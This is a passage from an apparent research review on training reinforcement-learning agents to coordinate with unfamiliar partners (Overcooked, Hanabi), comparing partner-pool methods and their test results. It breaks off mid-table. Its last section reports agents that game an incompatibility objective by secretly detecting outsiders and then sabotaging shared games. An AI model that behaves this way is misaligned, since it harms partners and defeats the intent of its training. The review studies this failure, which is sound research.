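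Treutlein and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a game with two levers and two rounds, where a match earns 1 point and a mismatch loses 1. Both players should choose at random in the first round and again after a mismatch. After a match, "repeat" and "switch" are equally good rules. Two players with the same rule average 0.5 points over the game. If one repeats and the other switches, every first-round match leads to a mismatch, and they average −0.5. The coin-tossers above avoid this only because both stay after a match.

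Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning rule can solve the problem for every possible partner. In one of their examples, partners do not forgive. The player and the partner earn 2 if they both choose the first action or both choose the second, and 0 if they choose one of each. The partner also has a safe third action that always earns 1. One type of partner chooses the first action until the player departs from it once, then plays safe for ever. Another type does the same with the second action. The player does not know which type it has met, and whichever action it tries first will make one type play safe for ever. The best it can do is choose at random, which averages 1.5 with each type, while a player who knew the type would get 2.

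Their main result also covers partners who do forgive, in the sense that a player who sticks to one lever from now on will get the same long-run average whatever happened before. For any learning rule in an endless game with N levers (at least three), they construct such a partner, with whom the learner falls short of the best fixed lever by almost

½ × ((N − 2) / N)²

points per round or more. With ten levers, that is about 0.32 of a possible 1 point. The partner achieves this by taking longer and longer to settle down, so the learner never finds out what a lever would eventually earn. This is a worst case, and few real partners would behave so awkwardly. But the guarantees that exist for learning with a partner assume that the partner's response becomes clear within a limited time. Frozen partners that always pull the same lever satisfy that assumption from the first round, while a partner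 who is also learning may not.

### Fictitious Co-Play

The best-known version of the two-stage recipe is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced and tested in Overcooked. They wanted partners with different conventions and different levels of skill, and obtained both from ordinary self-play. They trained 32 agents that differed only in their random seed, so that separate runs could settle on different conventions. From each run they kept three checkpoints, which are saved copies of the policy at different stages of training:

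- the untrained network, which acts more or less at random
- the version whose reward was closest to half the final level
- the fully trained agent.

This gave them 96 frozen partners, though they had to train only 32. (Later methods deliberately train partners to differ from one another.) The cooperator had a recurrent network and trained with partners drawn uniformly from the pool. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as three agents trained for comparison. One trained in self-play, one in a population of 32 agents that learned together, and one with a model of human play.

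The researchers first tested all four agents with three groups of held-out partners. The first was a human proxy, built from recorded games not used to build the model of human play. The second consisted of 60 self-play agents with new seeds, four network designs and three levels of training. The third contained only the untrained networks from the second. Each pair played ten games of 540 steps in each of five kitchens, and the score was the number of soups delivered. Fictitious Co-Play scored highest with all three groups, and with the human proxy it beat even the agent trained with a model of human play.

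To find out which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained further cooperators without the early checkpoints, with more varied network designs in the pool, or with both changes. The average deliveries per game were:

| Held-out partner | Full method | No early checkpoints | Varied networks added | Varied networks, no early checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
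| Self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Dropping the early checkpoints cut deliveries by more than half with the human proxy and by almost nine-tenths with untrained networks. Varying the network designs recovered part of the loss but added nothing when the early checkpoints were kept. The result for untrained networks is the least surprising, since only the cooperators that kept the early checkpoints had trained with such partners. The human proxy is a fairer test because it came from human games rather than self-play.

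Strouse and colleagues also varied the number of self-play runs from 4 to 128, keeping three checkpoints from each. With the human proxy, deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 runs to 10.6 with 32, then levelled off. Twelve partners from 4 runs were therefore much more useful than 32 fully trained partners from 32 runs, which gave only 4.7 deliveries. Differences in skill seem to have mattered more than differences between seeds, at least in these kitchens. The cooperator may have learned to recognize weak partners and do more of the work itself, or the weak partners may have led it into a wider range of situations, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

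### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents, four games in each kitchen, and earned a bonus of 10 cents per soup. After every two games, they rated which of the two partners they preferred.

Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups overall than teams with any of the other agents (p < 0.001 for each comparison). In each kitchen, they did at least as well as the others. The version without early checkpoints was again clearly worse (p < 0.001). People also preferred Fictitious Co-Play to every alternative, though its lead over the agent trained with a model of human play was narrow (p = 0.047). They preferred that agent to the population-trained agent, even though teams with the two delivered about the same number of soups.

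The recordings suggest two reasons for the extra soups. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved in 35% of steps, more than the other agents in every kitchen but one, probably because people blocked it less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". In kitchens with two pots, the agent used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. These habits would help with almost any human partner, so they do not show whether the agent treated one person differently from another.

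### Does the cooperator adapt during the game?

A policy can achieve a high average score over the pool without adapting much to each partner. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, published in 2026, argues that a single cooperator trained with the whole pool often becomes a static generalist, which behaves in much the same way with everyone and does tolerably well. The best policy for F(c) may be adaptive, but an adaptive policy has to contain several strategies and remember enough to choose between them. A generalist is easier to learn, and training can get stuck on one. Fictitious Co-Play later scored low in Overcooked V2, where partners may have to agree on a way of working during the game, which would be consistent with it having learned a static generalist.

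The paper's 16-round signalling game illustrates the problem. In each round, the first player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters. The second player guesses the number, gaining 1 point if right and losing 1 if wrong, or passes for 0. The number is then revealed, so the second player can learn the code. If the first player always signals and uses a different letter for each number, a perfect learner could pass the first time it saw each of three letters and work out the fourth by elimination, so it would score at least 13 out of 16 with any such code. In the experiment, however, the single cooperator struggled as the pool grew and the codes became more varied.

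The proposed alternative trains several specialists and chooses between them during play. It first measures the similarity of two partner pairs, A and B, by how well they do when they exchange players:

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

The subscripts indicate the seat. The value is 1 if exchanging players does not reduce performance and close to 0 if the mixed pairs fail. A clustering algorithm uses these values to group similar partners, and a separate cooperator trains with each group.

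The method recognizes a new partner using networks that predict what a partner is about to do, such as fetching an onion or delivering a soup. One network is trained on all partners, and each of the others on a single group. The cooperator starts the game with a randomly chosen specialist. During the game, it compares each group network's predictions with those of the general network and switches to the specialist for the group whose predictions match best.

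The researchers compared this method with a single cooperator in seven Overcooked kitchens, using ten training partners and ten held-out ones. It matched or beat the single cooperator in six kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. Both methods improved when the pool grew from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit, but the specialists gained more. Removing either the grouping or the selection step lowered scores, which suggests that choosing the right specialist helped. However, the held-out partners were trained the same way as the pool, and no people took part, so the tests do not show whether the method can handle a partner who fits none of its groups.

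Jing and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the partners were of a kind the agents had not met in training. They studied in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network stays fixed after training but is supposed to improve from one game to the next by reading a record of its recent play. Their agents learned from games of Overcooked V2, recorded as a fresh policy learned to play with each of 80 partners. These partners came from four methods of building pools, including Fictitious Co-Play. The study used two methods of training the agents. Algorithm Distillation trains a network to continue such records of improvement, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer trains it to predict what an expert would do, given examples of play with the same partner.

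Each agent played 100 games with the same rule-based partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) leaves this setting to future work on language models. The partners came from four families, ranging from barely helpful to almost self-sufficient. Scores hardly changed between the first 20 games and the last 20. Across the six familiar kitchens, Algorithm Distillation averaged 8.1 points and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer 7.4, while an agent that moved at random also averaged 7.4. In one kitchen, the trained agents did worse than random moves, averaging −7.9 and −15.9 against 0, because Overcooked V2 deducts points for wrong deliveries.

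Jing and colleagues tried giving the networks longer records, more layers, the partner's actions as an extra input, and a different form of memory. They also tried training for reward instead of imitation. None of these fixes produced clear improvement during play. With held-out partners trained by reinforcement learning, the agents scored somewhat higher but still barely improved from game to game.

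The flat scores are more informative in some kitchens than in others. In the four easier kitchens, the most capable partners earned 40 points with either trained agent and 35 to 40 with an agent that moved at random. These partners were doing nearly all the work themselves, so adaptation could add little. The other two kitchens left more room for adaptation to help, but scores stayed flat there too. However, none of these agents had played with the pool during training. They learned from records of the first 100 steps of other policies' games, so their failure is stronger evidence against this way of learning to adapt than against training with a pool.

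## How are diverse partners made, and how many are needed?

Fictitious Co-Play gets its variety from random seeds and unfinished training, so nothing guarantees that its partners will follow different conventions. The older alternative is to write partners by hand. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* points out that this takes an expert who knows what kinds of teammate the agent may meet, and that this knowledge is not always available. Researchers have therefore tried to produce distinct partners automatically. Early methods added a training bonus for partners that differed from one another. Newer methods use a language model to generate the partners, or generate them while the cooperator is learning.

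### Rewarding partners for acting differently

*Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) adds a term to the training objective that grows as the partners' games become easier to tell apart. A trajectory is the record of every situation and action in a game. The paper's measure generalizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is how much information a trajectory gives about which partner played. The divergence is zero if all partners play alike. With K equally likely partners, its maximum is log K, which it reaches when any single game is enough to identify the partner.

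Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, compare the partners' choices of action in each situation instead of whole games. They start from the average policy of the pool,

p̄(a | o) = (1/K) Σₖ pₖ(a | o)

which is the probability that a randomly chosen partner takes action a after observing o. The entropy of a policy, H(p) = −Σₐ p(a | o) log p(a | o), measures how unpredictable its next action is. For the average policy it has two parts:

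H(p̄) = (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ) + JSD(p₁, …, p_K)

The sum is the average randomness of the individual partners. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence again, this time between their choices of action, and it measures how much the partners disagree. Zhao and colleagues call H(p̄) the population entropy. Each partner trains in self-play and receives, at every step,

r − α log p̄(a | o)

where r is the game's ordinary reward and α is the weight of the bonus. If the pool rarely takes an action in some situation, p̄ is small and the action earns a large bonus.

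Zhao and colleagues started with a more direct measure of diversity, the partners' own entropy plus the average divergence between every two partners. That divergence has no upper limit, which can make training unstable, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the pool's size. Population entropy avoids both problems. They prove that it never exceeds the direct measure, so a pool with high population entropy also scores high on the direct measure.

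However, the formula can give the same bonus to partners who disagree with each other as to partners who each act randomly. Suppose one partner always turns left at a junction and another always turns right. Their average policy goes each way half the time, so its entropy is log 2. Two partners who both toss a coin at the junction have the same average policy and the same entropy, although they don't have different conventions.

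With a large bonus, much of the extra entropy may be randomness. In the Overcooked kitchen Counter Circuit, population entropy was 0.99 without the bonus, 1.15 with α = 0.01 and 1.79 with α = 0.04. The maximum for a game with six actions is log 6 ≈ 1.79, so a partner drawn from the last pool was in effect moving at random. Zhao and colleagues also describe a video of five pairs of cooks. All five pairs followed similar routines without the bonus, but their play was more varied and less predictable with it, and one cook threw an onion into a random spot.

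Both methods still produced useful training partners in Hanabi. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared them in the two-player game, using five partners in each pool. The cooperators were then tested with 40 unseen agents trained by four ordinary self-play methods. They averaged 14.1 points after training with Trajectory Diversity partners and 15.6 with Maximum Entropy partners, while self-play agents averaged 7.7. Each of the first two scores is uncertain by about 3 points, so the comparison doesn't show which diversity method is better.

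### Sampling difficult partners more often

If every partner in a pool is equally likely to join the next game, the cooperator can raise its average return by improving with easy partners and neglecting the difficult ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore rank the partners by how well the cooperator currently does with them. The partner with the highest return gets rank 1 and the one with the lowest gets rank K. Partner k then joins the next game with probability

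P(k) = rank(k)^β / Σⱼ rank(j)^β

With β = 0, all partners are equally likely to be chosen. With β = 1 and four partners, the probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the easiest partner to the hardest. The ranks change as the cooperator learns, so a partner that has become easy appears less often.

As β grows, training comes closer to always choosing the most difficult partner. The goal is then no longer the highest average but the highest return with the worst partner,

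max_c minₖ J(c, pₖ)

Zhao and colleagues prove that if a person's policy is close enough to that of some partner in the pool, the cooperator's return with its worst partner also sets a lower limit on its return with that person. The guarantee therefore depends on the pool including a partner who plays much like the person.

Researchers can use similar rules to choose training kitchens instead of partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) reports an experiment with 6,000 automatically generated Overcooked kitchens. Choosing kitchens by the agent's return gave better results with a human proxy than choosing them by regret, an estimate of how far the agent falls short of the best possible score.

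### Partners that a language model describes and writes

Statistical measures count every difference in movement, including differences that don't matter to a teammate. *PopGen* (October 2026) gives the example of two chefs who both only carry onions but take different routes through a kitchen. Trajectory Diversity would count them as diverse, but a cooperator should respond to both in the same way, by fetching a dish and serving the soup. A pool can therefore score well on such a measure and still contain only one strategy.

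PopGen tries to avoid this by defining the differences in words. It has two stages. In the first, a language model reads a description of the game and proposes ways of playing it, such as being an "onion-to-pot master". It proposes many more than the pool needs, with an estimated probability for each, and then selects the best. To check the variety of the result, the researchers convert each description into a vector that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and average the distance over all pairs:

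D = average of √(2(1 − eₖ · eₗ))

where eₖ and eₗ are the embeddings of two descriptions, scaled to length 1.

Nonsensical descriptions can easily be varied, so a language model also graded the descriptions out of 15 for how realistic, relevant and specific they were. When the researchers asked a model for 30 behaviours one at a time, without showing it the earlier answers, the descriptions scored 14.5 for quality but only 0.45 for diversity. PopGen's procedure raised diversity to 0.73 but lowered quality to 12.7.

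In the second stage, the language model turns each description into a policy written as a Python function. The policy plays several test games with a scripted partner. A model that can read images then uses screenshots and game records to judge whether the policy behaved as described in each game. If too few games pass, another model suggests corrections and the language model rewrites the code. This repeats until enough games pass or the attempts run out.

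The judge accepted 66% of games on average, so many policies followed their descriptions only some of the time. An alternative is to have the language model write a reward function for each description and train a network on it. With the same descriptions, this gave partners that behaved as described in only 43% of games. Cooperators trained with the written programs also scored higher with held-out partners in all four of the paper's environments:

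- Point-Mass Rendezvous, the game of meeting at one of four landmarks
- Level-Based Foraging, in which players collect food and some items take both of them to lift
- Predator-Prey, in which a player can catch a rabbit alone for 0.5 points or a stag with help for 2
- Overcooked, in a kitchen called Large Room, with rewards for individual steps of the work as well as for serving soup.

Each pool had four partners, except Fictitious Co-Play's, which had twelve, three from each of four runs. The researchers tested every cooperator with four held-out partners per environment and repeated the whole experiment five times. PopGen had the highest average score in all four environments. In Overcooked it averaged 120.9, compared with 86.3 for the next best method, CoMeDi, which trains partners to be incompatible with each other.

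The paper also reports the score with whichever held-out partner each cooperator did worst with:

| Method | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-Prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| Maximum Entropy | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Self-play pool | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |

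PopGen leads in every column, but Predator-Prey is the only one where its lead over the next best method is clearly larger than the variation between runs. In Overcooked, the standard deviation of its worst-case score is 44.6, larger than the score itself, so some runs must have scored far below the average.

PopGen's average in Overcooked also depends heavily on one held-out partner, which loads onions and starts the pot but never serves. PopGen cooperators scored 341 with this partner, and CoMeDi cooperators scored 81. With two other partners, which serve soup but never load onions, PopGen scored 53 each time, while CoMeDi scored 141 and 112. Without the first partner, CoMeDi would have the higher average, 88 to 47.

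The zeros in the Overcooked column come from cooperators that never loaded onions when paired with the held-out partners. They had no need to load onions in training, because their self-play partners did it. The researchers examined 20 self-play policies in this kitchen and found that fetching onions and putting them in the pot made up 80% of the work. Hardly any of the policies ever served a soup. The self-play partners were therefore both alike and poor at the game, so it is difficult to tell how much of PopGen's advantage comes from variety and how much from competence.

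All the held-out partners were scripts written without a language model and never shown to the one that generated the pool. But each script does a particular job, such as only filling the pot, and PopGen's descriptions distinguish partners in much the same way. The test does not include people or independently trained networks, whose habits may be harder to describe in words.

### Partners made while the cooperator learns

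Making a pool in advance is expensive, since each partner usually needs its own training run. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient End-to-End Training Approach for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, dispense with the pool. Their method, E3T, makes each partner by mixing the cooperator's current policy c with a policy u that chooses every action with equal probability:

p = εu + (1 − ε)c

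If ε is 0.5, the partner acts at random about half the time and otherwise does what the cooperator would do in its place. The cooperator also has a module that predicts the partner's next action from the partner's recent behaviour. Yan and colleagues report that E3T trained much more efficiently than methods that use a pool of partners, and performed as well as or better than them in Overcooked.

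The random actions create situations that self-play would avoid, and they discourage the cooperator from relying on its partner to play perfectly. They help less with clashing conventions. In the one-shot lever game, an E3T partner pulls the cooperator's usual lever more often than any other, so the cooperator never practises with a partner that consistently chooses a different one.

The developer also has to choose ε. Yan and colleagues set it separately for different kitchens and partners. For Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone, they set it to 0, which is ordinary self-play. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) removes this choice by drawing a new ε between 0 and 1 for every partner, so partners range from copies of the cooperator to fully random players. It also gives some partners a lasting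 preference for certain actions, such as moving left or standing still.

Most of these partners would teach the cooperator little. The method therefore generates 8,192 at a time, has the cooperator play ten games with each, and scores the partner by how much the returns vary:

L(p) = Var(R₁, …, R₁₀)

L is zero if the cooperator always fails or always succeeds with a partner. It is highest when half the games earn nothing and the other half earn the maximum. The cooperator then trains with the 512 partners that have the highest L, and the method draws a new batch after every fourth round of training. Scoring each batch takes 81,920 games, but the partners need no training, and a whole training run takes minutes on one modern graphics processor.

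Ruhdorfer and colleagues also tried an extreme version of Zhao and colleagues' rule, choosing the partners with the lowest returns. In Overcooked this selected almost entirely random partners, and learning stalled. Extra practice with the most difficult partner is useful in a pool of trained partners, because even that partner can usually play the game, but a generator can produce partners too incompetent to learn from.

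High variance could have a similar flaw, because an erratic partner may make the returns vary whatever the cooperator does. But the partners with the highest variance had middling average returns. The method chose more random partners in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, and partners closer to the cooperator in kitchens that require tighter coordination. The partners' preferred direction of movement also changed during training, from one side, such as the right, to the other. Ruhdorfer and colleagues suggest that this change went against the cooperator's expectations and so made the returns more variable.

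The test covered the five original Overcooked kitchens, with six seeds per method and between four and nine held-out partners per kitchen. Some of these partners came from a method that trains incompatible partners, and others were planners, scripted cooks who did only part of the job, or players who moved at random or stood still. The average returns were:

| Training method | Average return |
|---|---|
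| Self-play | 40.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play, 48 partners | 45.2 |
| Maximum Entropy, 48 partners | 67.8 |
| E3T | 76.8 |
| Unsupervised Partner Design without action preferences | 85.6 |
| Unsupervised Partner Design without selection | 90.0 |
| Unsupervised Partner Design | 94.4 |

Most of the gain over E3T seems to come from the wider range of partners. The method scored 90.0 points with randomly chosen partners, and choosing them by variance added only 4.4, which is less than the standard deviation of the full method's score (8.1). The test partners also suited the method to some extent, because it trains with many partners that move at random or strongly prefer one action. In Forced Coordination, the method had no advantage over Fictitious Co-Play, scoring 48.7 points against 50.6.

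Twelve people aged 26 to 34 then played with four of the agents, one each trained by self-play, Maximum Entropy, E3T and Unsupervised Partner Design. Each person played one game with every agent in each of three kitchens, for 144 games in all, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which agent was playing. Teams with the Unsupervised Partner Design agent earned significantly more than teams with any other agent. Participants also rated it more adaptive, more human-like and less frustrating. The study was small and did not include a Fictitious Co-Play agent. Ruhdorfer and colleagues note that the ranking of Maximum Entropy and E3T reversed when people replaced the artificial partners, so tests between agents may not predict which method works best with people.

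The final version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds tests in Level-Based Foraging. Its abstract is also a little more cautious than the 2025 version's, describing the method's performance as consistently strong rather than consistently better than the alternatives.

### The ranking depends on the test partners

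Other researchers have found a different order. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, compared several methods in Burrito, a cooking game similar to Overcooked. They limited each player's view to a window of seven by seven squares, so that the partner was often out of sight. Each cooperator played with 12 held-out partners chosen for their different preferences. Combining their results with those of Ruhdorfer and colleagues and of PopGen gives this comparison:

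| Test | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy | E3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhdorfer and colleagues, five Overcooked kitchens | 45.2 | 67.8 | 76.8 |
| PopGen, one Overcooked kitchen | 40.5 | 33.8 | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, Open | 141.6 | 115.9 | 55.3 |
| Yang and colleagues, Hallway | 57.1 | 58.2 | 44.5 |
| Yang and colleagues, Forced Coordination | 21.9 | 17.6 | 21.0 |
| Yang and colleagues, Ring | 48.3 | 51.1 | 27.5 |

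Methods can be ranked within each row, but scores from different rows are not comparable. E3T came first in the study by Ruhdorfer and colleagues and last in three of the four Burrito kitchens. The choice of test partners may be one reason. Ruhdorfer and colleagues included random and stationary players, for which E3T is good preparation, while Yang and colleagues used partners with definite preferences. The restricted view may also matter, because E3T's cooperator relies on seeing its partner's recent actions. Maximum Entropy training scored far higher than Fictitious Co-Play in one study and about the same in the others, so its bonus for difference does not reliably produce a better pool.

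### How many partners are enough?

If partners differ only by chance, new ones soon start to repeat what the pool already contains. Suppose a game has N equally good conventions and each self-play run is equally likely to settle on any of them. After K runs, the expected number of conventions in the pool is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^K)

With ten conventions, 10 runs cover 6.5 on average, 20 runs cover 8.8 and 40 runs cover 9.9, so going from 20 runs to 40 adds only about one convention. For four runs and four conventions, the formula gives 2.7, close to the 2.8 landmarks that self-play pools covered on average in PopGen's rendezvous game.

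Rare conventions are a bigger problem. If only 2% of runs settle on a certain convention, a pool from 32 runs will lack it about half the time, and a pool from 128 runs about 8% of the time. Fictitious Co-Play's performance with a human proxy stopped improving at about 32 runs. That could mean the pool already had everything the test required, or that further runs kept producing the same few conventions.

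In a simple game, a few deliberately chosen partners can be enough. In another *PopGen* experiment in Overcooked, the researchers filled pools of eight with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 distinct partners, using copies for the remaining places. They generated five separate pools for each number. With one or two distinct partners, every cooperator failed completely with at least one held-out partner. With three or more, the worst-case score rose sharply, reaching as much as 39 on average. Adding the fourth partner raised the average score by 34%, and after that the gains levelled off. The diversity of the descriptions also stopped growing at four, so the later partners may have been variations on earlier ones. The test used one kitchen with only a few jobs to divide, and four scripted partners, so it doesn't show how many partners other games need.

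Hui and colleagues studied larger pools in Hanabi, where the main obstacle is the computing resources they require. In an ordinary pool, each partner has its own network and store of recorded games, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of partners. On a server with 128 GB of memory and 48 GB of graphics memory, Trajectory Diversity and Maximum Entropy training could fit only one partner in the five-player game.

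Their method, Scalable Population Training, puts the whole pool into one network. The partners share the large part that interprets observations and remembers the game, and each has only a small part of its own to choose actions. The marginal cost of another partner is therefore low. Training takes about 15 hours on two consumer graphics cards. Because partners that share so much could easily end up alike, the method adds a bonus based on

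I(A; U | H)

which is the information that an action A gives about which partner U chose it, when the history H is known. If every partner is equally likely, this is the same quantity as the disagreement term in the Maximum Entropy formula, without the term for each partner's own randomness. The training algorithm uses an approximation that is easier to calculate. It penalizes a partner's network for favouring the actions that other partners choose in the same situation.

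Under the memory limit, Scalable Population Training scored 11.4 with the 40 self-play strangers, compared with 6.7 for Maximum Entropy and 4.2 for Trajectory Diversity. Most of that advantage comes from having more partners. When Hui and colleagues gave the other methods the same shared network, the differences shrank. These are the scores with strangers in five-player Hanabi, by pool size:

| Partners in the pool | Trajectory Diversity | Maximum Entropy | Scalable Population Training |
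|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| 8 | 9.9 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| 15 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 9.1 |

Going from two partners to five helped every method, and going from five to eight helped less or not at all. With 15 partners, all three methods scored lower than with eight. The study used only four seeds per method, and for Scalable Population Training the difference between 8 and 15 partners is not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Maximum Entropy's inter-seed cross-play score, however, fell from 11.0 to 6.8, a drop well beyond the uncertainty.

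Hui and colleagues don't explain the decline. It may have occurred because every model trained for 500 rounds, so a cooperator with 15 partners practiced with each one only about half as much as a cooperator with eight. If so, a larger pool might still help with longer training. The shared network may also have trouble representing so many different partners at once.

The cooperator's other training games also mattered. In this study, the partners learned alongside the cooperator instead of being frozen. Hui and colleagues compared six ways of arranging the games. The worst had the cooperator play only with partners who were learning to suit it. Adding games between the cooperator and a copy of itself made this arrangement the best.

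### Why near-copies add so little

An exact copy of a partner adds nothing new to F(c), the cooperator's average return over the pool. If a pool contains m distinct partners and partner k appears nₖ times among its K places, then

F(c) = Σₖ (nₖ/K) J(c, pₖ)

where the sum runs over the m distinct partners. Copying every partner equally often leaves F unchanged. Copying one of them more often only increases its weight, so the cooperator practises more with that partner and less with the rest. Near-copies have almost the same effect, because they reward the same responses.

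When Hui and colleagues removed the bonus for difference from Scalable Population Training in two-player Hanabi, the partners soon chose the same action in almost every situation. Training scores gave no sign of a problem, staying high both for the cooperator with its partners and for the partners with each other. But with strangers, the cooperator did worse than one trained with the bonus. Making the bonus ten times larger made the partners worse at the game without making them more varied.

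Different-looking partners can be redundant too, if the same response suits them all. Rahman, Cui and Stone, in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, therefore count responses instead of partners. A minimum coverage set is the smallest set of policies that includes a best response to every possible partner. One policy is the best response to both of PopGen's onion carriers, even though they take different routes, but a cook who only serves soup requires another. Rahman and colleagues attribute their method's success to finding partners that require new responses instead of repeatedly finding redundant ones. By this standard, the pool needs at least one partner for each response the cooperator has to learn, and that number depends on the game. A kitchen with a few jobs to share may need only a handful of partners, whereas a single colour-based convention in Hanabi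 can have up to 120 versions.

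## Why can partners trained to be different turn into saboteurs?

To collect partners that require different responses, a training method has to detect when two partners require the same response. One test is to swap players between two teams. If the mixed teams fail, the original teams are incompatible. Several methods therefore train each new partner to do well with a copy of itself and badly with the rest of the pool. Partners can achieve this by finding new conventions, but also by deliberately ruining the game for outsiders.

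### Measuring difference by incompatibility

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, proposed a method of this kind called LIPO. As Loo and colleagues write it, partner pₖ maximizes

J(pₖ, pₖ) − λ maxⱼ X(pₖ, pⱼ)

where X(pₖ, pⱼ) = J(pₖ, pⱼ) + J(pⱼ, pₖ) is the cross-play return with another pool member, added up over both seatings, and λ sets how much low cross-play counts. Because of the maximum, the penalty depends on the pool member that suits pₖ best. A partner can't escape it by being incompatible with most of the pool while duplicating one member.

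Best-response diversity, or BRDiv, is the method that *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* introduced. It trains K partners q₁ to q_K and a matching response for each, c₁ to c_K. Together they maximize

Σₖ J(cₖ, qₖ) + α Σ [J(cₖ, qₖ) − J(cⱼ, qₖ)] + α Σ [J(cₖ, qₖ) − J(cₖ, qⱼ)]

where the last two sums run over all pairs with j ≠ k. Each matched pair earns credit for playing well together, and further credit for beating the teams that result when either member plays with someone else's match.

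The same paper illustrates the idea with two players who must meet at landmark A or landmark B. A pool of partners who all walk to A by different routes can score as diverse on a statistical measure, but a cooperator trained with it learns only to go to A. If a meeting earns 1 point, any two of these partners also earn 1 point together, whichever player each one controls, so each scores 1 − 2λ under LIPO. A partner who walks to B earns nothing with them and scores the full 1.

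Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in a small game called Blind Bandits. Two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's choices. Many joint plans lead to one reward, S, and all are compatible with each other. Only one leads to the other reward, G, and it is incompatible with the rest. A pool chosen by a statistical measure of diversity can fill up with different plans for S. When Sarkar and colleagues trained one partner in self-play and then penalized a second for scoring well in cross-play with it, the second consistently found G in ten runs.

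They also give a reason to expect incompatible partners to be useful. Suppose a pool already contains some conventions, and for each test partner we use the pool member that suits it best. Adding convention pₙ raises the expected return by at least

P(n) × [J(pₙ, pₙ) − maxₖ J(pₙ, pₖ)]

where P(n) is the probability that a future partner follows pₙ. The bracket is the improvement for such a partner, who previously had to make do with the closest existing convention. Training can measure the bracket but has no way of knowing P(n), so the methods leave it out. This omission makes room for sabotage, because a partner who ruins games with outsiders can have a very large bracket even if nobody would ever play like it.

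### How a partner learns to recognize outsiders

Sarkar and colleagues describe how sabotage could develop in Overcooked:

1. In self-play, one cook leaves a plate in an odd place and its copy picks the plate up. The detour takes only a few steps, so the self-play return hardly drops.
2. In cross-play, the other cook never learned this opening. It ignores the plate and carries on fetching onions.
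3. The untouched plate tells the first cook that its partner is an outsider. In training, this situation arises only in cross-play games, where the objective rewards a low return.
4. The first cook learns to do nothing for the rest of the game. Self-play games never reach this situation, so the change costs nothing there.

Researchers call such an opening a handshake. It can be simpler than the one with the plate, because any difference between what a player observes in self-play and in cross-play can serve the same purpose. The two cooks may make soup in exactly the same way, yet their cross-play return is close to zero, so they count as different under the objective.

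*Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same behaviour in agents trained for high self-play scores and low cross-play scores. The agents detected when they were playing with an outsider and then played cards that could not fit, which costs the team its lives.

Loo and colleagues measured how often this happens. To the game in which two players meet at one of four landmarks, they added a boundary that ended the game if a player crossed it, so a player could easily ruin a game by leaving the area. They trained eight partners and paired each with the ones before it. With LIPO, a player crossed the boundary in 59% of cross-play games, averaged over the eight partners. Some of these exits may have been due to poor play rather than sabotage, since LIPO's partners also scored poorly with their own copies (2.1, compared with 30.7 for partners trained with CoMeDi,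 Sarkar and colleagues' method).

### A payoff table in which sabotage wins

Sabotage does not even require a handshake. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show this with a game that lasts one move. Player X chooses A or B, player Y chooses C, D or E, and both receive the number in the table:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
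| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The goal is a pool of two pairs. The sensible choice is one pair that plays A and C and another that plays B and E. Each pair earns 1, and both mixed teams earn 0. Now suppose the Y player of the first pair switches from C to D. Its own team drops to 0.9, but when it plays with the X player of the other pair, the result drops from 0 to −1. Adding up the self-play returns and subtracting λ times the cross-play returns gives:

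| Pool | Self-play | Cross-play | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
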